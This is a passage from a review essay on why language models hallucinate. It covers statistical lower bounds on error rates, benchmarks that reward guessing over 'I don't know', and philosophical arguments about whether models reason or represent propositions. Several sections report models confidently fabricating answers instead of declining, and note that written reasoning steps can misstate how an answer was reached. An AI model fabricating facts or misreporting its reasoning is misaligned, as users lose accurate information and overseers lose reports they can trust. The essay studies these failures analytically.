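|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricco and colleagues | Separate encoder's | None | Same question, but no control for length | Ten models, but a new direction for every question |
| Korun | Models' input embeddings | None | No answers to compare; prompt topics differ in the follow-ups | Clusters in 11 small models; hallucination types tested only in GPT-2 small |
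| Modenbach | Model's internal vectors | Swapped tokens, but did not change the geometry in the model | Chess only, with no true or false labels | A second model, with the opposite correlation for pieces |

Ricco and colleagues have the best evidence that hallucinations have a recognisable geometry, but they measured it outside the model. Modenbach measured the model's internal space but did not measure hallucination, and Korun's types of hallucination have yet to separate reliably even in a small model. Suresh and colleagues suppressed features, and Ruscio and Thompson edited answer support. These experiments come closer to a causal test because both changed internal vectors and then examined the output.

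Researchers could do the same for scatter. They could record a model's own vectors while it answers each question many times, and use half of the questions to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On the other half, they would push the vectors along that direction and compare the result with that of random pushes of the same size. If false answers became right ones, and not just refusals, the direction would have a causal role in those errors.

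## How much do statistics and test incentives explain without looking inside the model?

A model can't learn a person's birthday if the date appears nowhere in its training data, however training arranges its latent space, so some hallucinations should be predictable from the data alone. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, later with colleagues at OpenAI, have proved lower limits on how often a model must make such errors. They also argue that the usual tests reward models for guessing.

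### Why a good predictor invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from the difference between predicting text and producing it. If someone types "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna" on a phone, the keyboard can sensibly suggest "sandwich". But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write false ones, because it has no information about what most people ate.

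Kalai and Vempala's result concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things happen. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. They apply this idea to the pieces of information a model produces, not to single words. Real text regularly includes facts that weren't in the training data, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to unseen statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more are false than true, so nearly all the unseen statements it produces are false.

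The size of the reserve follows from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose half the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch that no other report mentions. A report removed at random would then have an even chance of describing a lunch missing from the rest, so the next report to arrive should also be new about half the time. With n training documents, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√n

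and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. It doesn't depend on the network's design. It does assume that the training text contains no false statements, that each document contains at most one fact of this sort, and that the unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. The last assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit.

Kalai and Vempala say their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce errors while making the model less calibrated. The result also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data.

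### From writing statements to checking them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a more general bound by showing that a calibrated model can't write valid statements reliably unless it can also recognise them. They start with a finite set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are false. The training text contains only valid ones. In a recognition test, half of the items come from the same source as the training text and half are randomly chosen false statements. Researchers can apply this test to any language model by counting a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

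Suppose there are ten valid statements, all equally common in real text, and 1,000 false ones, so the threshold is 0.1%. A model has learned eight of the ten and gives each a probability of 10%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the other 1,002 statements, at about 0.02% each. It therefore accepts the eight and rejects everything else. The two valid statements it wrongly rejects make up 10% of the test, so its error rate on the test is 10%. When it writes, 19.96% of its statements are false, about twice that rate.

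The factor of two holds in general. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. If the model rejects valid statements that make up a share q of real text, they account for q/2 of the test. A calibrated model then devotes about q of its own output to statements below the threshold. At most |V| of these are valid, each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the rest of that output must be false. Adding the two cases gives

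error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total frequency in real text. In the example, the bound is 20% − 1% − 0, or 19%.

In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound against models that never make an error. The table shows the same check with the ten valid statements, one of which is now "I don't know".

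| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, has learned eight statements | 10% | 0% | 19% | 19.96% |
| Repeats only the eight it has learned | 10% | 20% | −1% | 0% |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 45% | 90% | −1% | 0% |
| Matches real text perfectly | 0% | 0% | −1% | 0% |

The second and third models avoid errors by being miscalibrated. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, works against this because it minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over real text. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor and rescale the total to 100%, the loss initially changes at a rate equal to δ. So unless δ is zero, some small adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions, and training should find it if the network is flexible enough.

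Post-training has different aims from pretraining. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies most directly to base models, and an assistant can avoid it by declining to answer.

### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's reasoning, about 20% of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, a calibrated base model has to guess in about 20% of cases. Each guess has a 364/365 chance of being wrong, so the error rate is about 19.95%.

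The theorem that Kalai and colleagues prove includes corrections for chance. If s is the share of mentions that occur once and N is the number of mentions, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 1,000 mentions, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. If the share stayed at 20% in a dataset of a billion mentions, that term would be only 0.005 and the bound would be 19%. One should therefore expect the 20% figure from a large dataset, but 1,000 birthday mentions are too few to prove it.

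Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in the data and picks a random date for everyone else. It therefore gets all 200 birthdays that appeared once right, and is wrong only about people missing from the data. The bound uses the 200 only to estimate how many such people there are. A real network may well get a fact wrong after seeing it once, but the bound doesn't rely on that.

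A model could avoid these guesses by writing "I don't know", and the theorem allows the training text to contain that phrase. But a calibrated model uses it as often as people do in similar text, and people seldom write about a birthday just to say they don't know it. This helps explain why a model that lacks an answer tends to guess, at least before post-training.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines truth only by its source. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. Kalai and Vempala had already written that they could separate facts from training text without changing the results. The 2025 version does this by letting researchers divide plausible statements into valid and false however they like, provided the training text contains only valid ones. Real training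 text contains many falsehoods, which should generally raise the error rate.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by awarding one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns none. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, so the model scores higher by declining.

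A guess with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L, where L is the penalty for an error. This is above zero only if c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Guess pays if the chance is above | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

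Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

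They then tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answers every question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table compares the models with and without this check when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or so because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
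|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

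Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question itself. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym. A model can adjust to the stakes only if the prompt specifies them. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised the scores of all four models, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

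But the check also raised the models' scores when the researchers penalised errors without saying so in the prompt. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Penalising errors is therefore enough to favour the check, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. The check also improved scores slightly under an open rubric with no penalty, but there the researchers had changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining, so that improvement isn't evidence that open rubrics reward caution.

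The results with higher penalties make it harder to blame test incentives alone. When the prompt stated a penalty of three or nine points, the models declined more often, but without the check all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Training may have made guessing such a strong habit that an instruction can't undo it, or the models may be poor at judging how likely they are to be right. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

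The argument is also partly about how developers behave, and the evidence for that part is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests favour guessing, but not how much less models would hallucinate if the tests changed. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA, so the company evidently doesn't judge models by accuracy on one test alone. Horokh and Rizzo note that in 2026 Anthropic used a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. To measure the effect of incentives, researchers could post-train two copies of the same base model with rewards that differ only in the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a test that states its penalty would still be somewhat artificial, since users rarely specify how certain they want an answer to be.

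### How often newer models guess

The four models in that experiment date from 2025. For three models from the first half of 2026, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. The rates are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand. The same page gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, so its accuracy and hallucination rate can't both be shares of all the questions.

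The hallucination rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.5 declined at most 14% of those questions and Claude Opus 4.7 at most 64%. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers, calculated the same way, was over 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests use different questions, so comparing their results can't show a trend. But within each test, the models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the right answer. Missing facts can't explain this variation, since a model can decline to answer questions about facts its training data left out. Differences in post-training are a more likely explanation.

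### Must every model hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much stronger claim that no computable language model can avoid hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models and all possible inputs, then define the right answer to each input as something other than the output of the model with the same number. In the invented example below, the right answer is that model's output plus one.

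| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| Right answer | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Model 2 answers inputs 0 and 1 correctly but fails on input 2, and every other model on the list also fails on the input that matches its own number. Xu and colleagues extend this by making the right answer to each input differ from the outputs of all models up to that number, so every model fails on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by proving that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs.

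The proof is sound, but it has little to do with ordinary mistakes. It defines the right answers so that they contradict the models' outputs, whereas Canberra is the capital of Australia regardless of what a model outputs. The same construction works against any computer program that always produces an output, including a calculator, so it doesn't identify a weakness specific to language models.

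It also allows only one right output for each input, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample under the ordinary meaning of "hallucination". A program of limited use could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

A diagonalisation proof of this kind shows that a model fails on infinitely many inputs, not that it fails often. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but no user would ever type one. The proof therefore doesn't establish what *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from it, that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

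### What the statistics leave to representation

The singleton bound covers arbitrary facts that the training data leaves out, such as the birthdays of private individuals. It allows a model to get every country's capital right, because the data mentions all of them many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound explains less well why models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Kalai and Vempala observe that a publication's title usually appears in several places, such as the author's website and library indexes, so few titles should occur only once.

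Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from what they call a poor model, one that can't represent the relevant distinction or hasn't learned it well. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model gives "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two sentences are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only possible endings, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

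They could derive that rate because they knew exactly which information a trigram model discards. Nobody has a full list of what a transformer discards, so to find out what a particular model fails to represent, researchers have to examine its vectors or run experiments on its outputs. Sometimes a model's design helps explain an error. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which contains one, probably because it processes the word as tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly.

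The bound also doesn't explain why a model misses something it has learned or been given in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mistook one scientist for another even when it could state the facts that told them apart, and Calderon and colleagues found that strong models encoded many facts they couldn't directly recall. In the question about the trunk in the forest, the deciding word was in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a summary to contradict its source, because a model can check one against the other.

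The theory also doesn't predict which wrong answer a model gives. For an unknown birthday, the wrong answers may follow no pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the correct date is in autumn. Other errors do follow a pattern, such as writing "Lyon" instead of "banana", or naming Elton John after a mention of *The Lion King*. The theory's bound can't explain these, because it would be the same if every wrong answer were absurd. They depend on associations in the training text, including common facts that overshadow rarer ones, and on how the model represents those associations.

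Incentives and representation may also both contribute to the same error. In the circuit that Anthropic described, a model declines to answer by default unless the name seems familiar. Tests that reward guessing could lead developers to favour models in which weak familiarity is enough to override that default. This would help explain why the model answers the question about the minor actor at all, and its learned associations would explain why it picks London.

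## Do hallucinations show that language models do not reason?

Some critics draw a larger conclusion from hallucination, that language models don't reason at all. Different writers supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Training teaches a language model only which words go with which.
2. Reasoning works on propositions. A proposition is what a statement says, the kind of thing that can be true or false.
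3. Hallucinations show that a model contains no propositions.
4. So a language model doesn't reason.

The answer depends largely on what "reasoning" means. Here it means drawing a conclusion that the given information supports, including in cases new to the reasoner. A stricter definition might require consciousness or a body, but hallucinations would then be irrelevant, since even a model that never made a mistake would fail to meet it.

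### What text alone can teach

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that systems can learn only patterns of words from text. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to convey with it. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A system that learns from text alone sees only the expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the pairs.

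Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who write to each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can send "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages got that reply before. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

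A current chatbot would probably give her usable advice, so the story now looks poor as a prediction. It is stronger as a claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller could say that the islander supplies the meaning when she reads the advice. But that claim gives no particular reason to expect false answers. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, because speakers can be mistaken or lie. Someone can understand "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and still wrongly believe it.

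Their argument also covers only systems that learn purely by predicting text. Many chatbots now also learn from images and from feedback on their answers. And predicting text can teach a network more than which words go together. The network that learned to predict Othello moves ended up representing the board, although its training data contained only lists of moves.

### The missing proposition

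In a 2025 conversation with the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist Steven Pinker said that models hallucinate for a systematic reason: "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". He thinks a model blends things that tend to occur together, so its output is plausible but not always factual. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a paper in the journal *Philosophies*, develops this remark into a theory.

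The paper describes two obstacles to a truthful model. The truth source problem is that nobody supplies the model with statements reliably marked as true. Training data includes myths and outdated science, and users can be wrong. The truth representation problem is that the model couldn't represent such statements properly even if it had them. Training on only true sentences would solve only the first problem. The paper attributes most fabrications to the second, since they usually don't appear in the training data.

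The paper defines a proposition as a separate unit that can combine with others and has a definite truth value, which can be true, false or a probability. It must be possible to find and change the unit on its own. The model's training or design must also connect it to a checkable fact or to a good substitute, such as a curated database.

The evidence that models lack such units comes largely from attempts to edit models. In one experiment the paper cites, a model had given "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and researchers edited it to answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia.

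This shows that the model doesn't store the two capitals separately, but it could still store both. *Language Without Propositions* says that current models do represent atomic propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. That is hard to reconcile with Pinker's "nothing", and it changes the objection from whether models have propositions to how they represent them.

People would probably also fail the requirement that each proposition can be edited separately. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Oslo also changes their beliefs about the friend's commute, rent and winters. Nobody knows how to change one of a person's beliefs without changing any others. If failing this requirement means that models don't have propositions, it seems to mean that people don't have them either.

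The paper also ties reasoning too closely to truth. Its example is "If it rains, the path will be wet. It is raining." The paper argues that a model must be able to establish that it is raining to conclude that the path will be wet. But valid reasoning requires only that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. A detective can work out what would follow if the butler were lying without knowing whether he is. In the same way, a model that cannot tell which statements are true could still reason from the ones in its prompt.

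The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar but less philosophical argument in *Humans versus Machines*. He writes that models can't distinguish truth from falsehood, have no reasoning process that guarantees correct inferences, and can't check their own work. He adds that true and false output come from the same statistical process, so even perfect data would leave some errors.

The point about perfect data agrees with Kalai and Vempala's theorem. But correct answers and hallucinations can come from the same process even if it includes reasoning, just as a student's right and wrong exam answers come from the same brain. The other claims are too strong. Several models have directions that separate simple true statements from false ones, and Kalai and colleagues showed that models can catch some of their own errors by comparing two answers. Marcus's claim that the reasoning isn't reliable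 is better supported, but it doesn't show that models don't reason.

### Chalmers's propositional interpretability

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) is more optimistic about finding propositions in a model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which he calls a rough draft, he wants researchers to find out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it takes to them, such as belief or desire. A list of active concepts isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

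Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which one program lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he uses a thin notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Map-like representations count too, although they aren't built like sentences.

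Researchers have already decoded propositions in small settings. One group trained probes to read from a network whether the key was in the chest in a small fictional world. In the Othello network, researchers changed the internal vector so that a probe read a black disc as white. The network's moves then fit a board with a white disc there, so the network was using the information that the probe detected.

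A later method combines three probes that can recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third finds which name belongs with which country. This addresses Pinker's worry about blends, because a model that only blended associated words couldn't distinguish "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru" from the same sentence with the countries swapped.

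Chalmers admits that these methods are limited and that the representations they find can be fragile. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as expected if it had incorporated the change. But its response to a prompt about a tower in Rome didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The probes also need labelled examples for each kind of proposition, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

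Chalmers answers the objection from hallucination by asking how stable a model's answers are. If a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, that suggests it has a belief, which is false if the answer is wrong. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, the model may have no settled belief, as people sometimes don't. Some critics add that models can't have beliefs because they learn to predict words, not to tell the truth. Chalmers replies that later training rewards true answers, and that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs.

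*Language Without Propositions* objects that a statement can be probable without being true. For example, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in text more often than the correction. This is a good reason to expect some false beliefs, but Chalmers claims only that the beliefs would be generally true.

The paper's deeper objection draws on Donald Davidson, whose work Chalmers builds on. Davidson held that we can interpret a creature as having beliefs only if most of them are true and consistent by our own standards. The paper argues that hallucinations are too pervasive for models to meet this condition.

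But it doesn't give an error rate to support this, and many of the highest error rates come from questions that researchers chose for their difficulty. The strongest models gave mostly correct answers about the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues used.

The paper also says that Chalmers is wrong to look for propositions in the middle layers, which it says post-training creates. It is mistaken about post-training, which adjusts the weights that pretraining has already set in every layer. Ferrando and colleagues, for instance, found features for known and unknown names in a base model, which has had no post-training.

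### One vector for each fact

*Language Without Propositions* proposes, as a remedy, giving each atomic proposition its own vector at right angles to all the others, so that developers could correct one without disturbing the rest. The idea comes from the logical atomism of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, in which no atomic proposition implies or excludes another. The paper presents this as a speculative research programme and raises the question of whether engineers could build it.

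One difficulty with the proposal is that a model has far more facts to store than coordinates. Superposition makes room for them by letting directions overlap, and the proposal would remove that overlap.

Independence also creates a problem for reasoning. If the Eiffel Tower really moved to Rome, a good model should change its travel advice too. The paper would handle such connections at a higher level of the model, where much of the difficulty of reasoning would then lie, but it doesn't explain how. Wittgenstein gave up on atomic propositions after he noticed that simple statements about degrees of a quality can exclude one another.

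Letting models look up facts is a simpler remedy that may achieve much of the same thing. In the conversation that inspired *Language Without Propositions*, Dawkins asked why a model couldn't look things up, and Pinker replied that some now do. The paper argues that this is ineffective because it leaves the truth representation problem unsolved. But almost all the errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists disappeared when the prompt included both profiles. The profiles supplied the relevant facts without changing how the models represented propositions.

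### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to "hallucination", which they say suggests that a model is trying to describe the world and misperceives it. They also reject "lying", since a liar has to care what is true in order to hide it. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech or text produced without concern for its truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims.

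Hicks and colleagues are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which doesn't require trying to deceive people about what one is doing. They suggest more tentatively that it may also produce hard bullshit, if its design to seem truthful counts as an intention. The Frankfurt passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* is stricter, because it requires any bullshitter to try to deceive people about what he is doing.

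If they are right, a model's true statements are as much bullshit as its false ones, because the label depends on how the text was produced. The label is therefore a poor guide to which answers will be wrong, and we can infer little from it about reasoning. A car salesman who doesn't care whether his claims are true may still reason well about which ones will persuade a buyer.

Training may also affect how indifferent models are. The tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise encourage this indifference, and penalising wrong answers would give developers a reason to train it away.

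Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that no training could eliminate hallucination. They draw on Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand things through their involvement in a world, with a past and future, moods and concerns. A transformer relates words only to other words. When a model violates something basic about the world as a result, such as the order of time, they call the error an "ontological hallucination". They also describe a "residual reasoning hallucination", in which a model imitates inference by recycling traces of human reasoning from its training text.

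In the main example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The model may write a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the correct dates for both men when asked directly.

That makes the example a poor fit for their theory. If the model can place both men in time, it has the information about the order of events but fails to use it, much as GPT-5.2 confused scientists even though it could state the facts that distinguish them. The model may also be accepting the user's premise.

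Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to added checks that hide an unchanged defect. If they count errors as evidence for their theory and explain away every improvement like this, it is hard to see what result would count against it. They also say that a transformer can only continue its text. It does have to produce a next token, but "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models can learn to write it.

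### People also remember words that weren't there

In 1995, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and asked them to write down what they remembered. Each list left out the word that connected the others, in this case "sleep". People still wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another. Many of them later felt confident that they had heard it.

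This looks a lot like the association between *The Lion King* and Elton John. Several related words strengthen another word until people falsely remember it. The people in the experiment could reason, so an error caused by association doesn't show an inability to reason.

The false memories also depend on people having to recall the list. If they could look at the list, they would see that "sleep" isn't on it. Similarly, models hallucinate less when the facts are in the prompt.

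Marcus rejects such comparisons, arguing that people say false things because they lie, misremember or don't think, whereas a model's errors come from reconstructing likely text. He adds that human failings don't excuse a machine that is supposed to be reliable. Both points are reasonable, and similar outputs don't prove that the mechanisms are alike.

*Language Without Propositions* also argues that people, unlike models, make mistakes within a system of beliefs that they can use to justify what they say. Some models write reasoning steps before answering, but the paper dismisses these as a fiction for the user's benefit.

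Those steps affect the model's answer, although they can be an inaccurate account of how it got there, as Chalmers also notes. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, made far fewer errors on the questions about scientists when it thought first, which would not happen if the steps played no part in producing the answer.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Errors that people would be unlikely to make pose a stronger challenge. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers name this kind of failure after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. They see it as a counterpart to hallucination that affects concepts instead of facts.

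The paper argues that exams can test people's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. The paper calls a smallest sufficient set of questions a keystone. Anyone who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept, provided that they make only human kinds of mistake. A model shows Potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but still applies the concept wrongly elsewhere.

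The researchers used definitions as the keystone for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted a concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples to make them fit or stop fitting. The table gives the share of wrong answers on concepts the model had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model produced an example or a non-example and later had to say which it was.

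| Model | Judging | Producing | Editing | Contradicts its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

The paper reports twice the figures given here for judging and for contradictions, so that 1 means no better than guessing. Its overall rate of 0.55 for judging therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

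Mancoridis and colleagues also describe an automatic test in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them, and grades its own answers. They report a rate of 0.62 and call it a lower bound, but this figure is doubled too, so the grade was unexpected in about 31% of cases. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then graded its answer as wrong. This error may show confusion about cousins, or just a mistake in counting generations.

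The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. It assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can recite a definition and then misapply it. The researchers acknowledge that one correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, but when they also required several correct judgments, the models did only modestly better on further examples. To address the concern that the tasks were too hard, they show errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, though scores from people on the same tasks would be better evidence.

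Even with these reservations, the results show that a model's good definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can apply the concept. They don't show that the models never reason, because most of the models' judgments were right. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different now.

Mathematical proof is a better test of reasoning, because the conclusion has to follow from the premises and one plausible but wrong step can invalidate the proof. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that sets new problems every year. The contest's coordinators graded its proofs. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model, but the company recruited former medallists to grade the proofs, so the grading was less independent.

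Claims about research mathematics need the same scrutiny. If a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, readers don't have to trust the company that announces it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the company's claim.

### What the errors allow us to conclude

The Olympiad proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models do not reason. Under the definition used here, a model reasons if it gets from a new problem to a conclusion that follows from it, and the model did this in the proofs. It may have recombined techniques from its training data, but students also recombine techniques they have learned. Hallucinations about other subjects don't change the fact that the model reasoned in these proofs.

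There is good evidence for a weaker conclusion, that models reason unreliably. It includes the Potemkin results and Hu and colleagues' everyday questions, such as the one about the car wash, some of which models got wrong even though the prompt contained everything they needed. But these are errors of inference, and an invented birthday is a different kind of error. Reasoning could not have supplied the date, although better judgment might have led the model to decline to answer.

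It is also possible that models can reason but fail to use the facts they have stored when they do. The reversal curse fits this explanation well, since it disappears when the fact is in the prompt. So do the results on the questions about scientists, where the models could make the comparison but didn't always recall the right facts.

Reasoning and recall overlap, however. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking often recovers facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly. Researchers could measure how much each contributes to hallucination by repeating Hu and colleagues' comparison, with and without the facts in the prompt, on many other kinds of question. Errors that remain when the prompt includes the facts would be failures of reasoning or of reading the prompt, while those that disappear would come from missing facts or a failure to retrieve them.

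## Do hallucinations show that models organise knowledge differently from people?

Even if language models reason, at least sometimes, they might still hallucinate because they organise knowledge differently from people. "Different organisation" can mean at least three things. A model may have different content, such as associations people haven't learned, or may lack information people have. It may have the same content in a different format, such as two unconnected facts where a person has one. Or it may have different access, so that it can't use a fact in a task where a person could.

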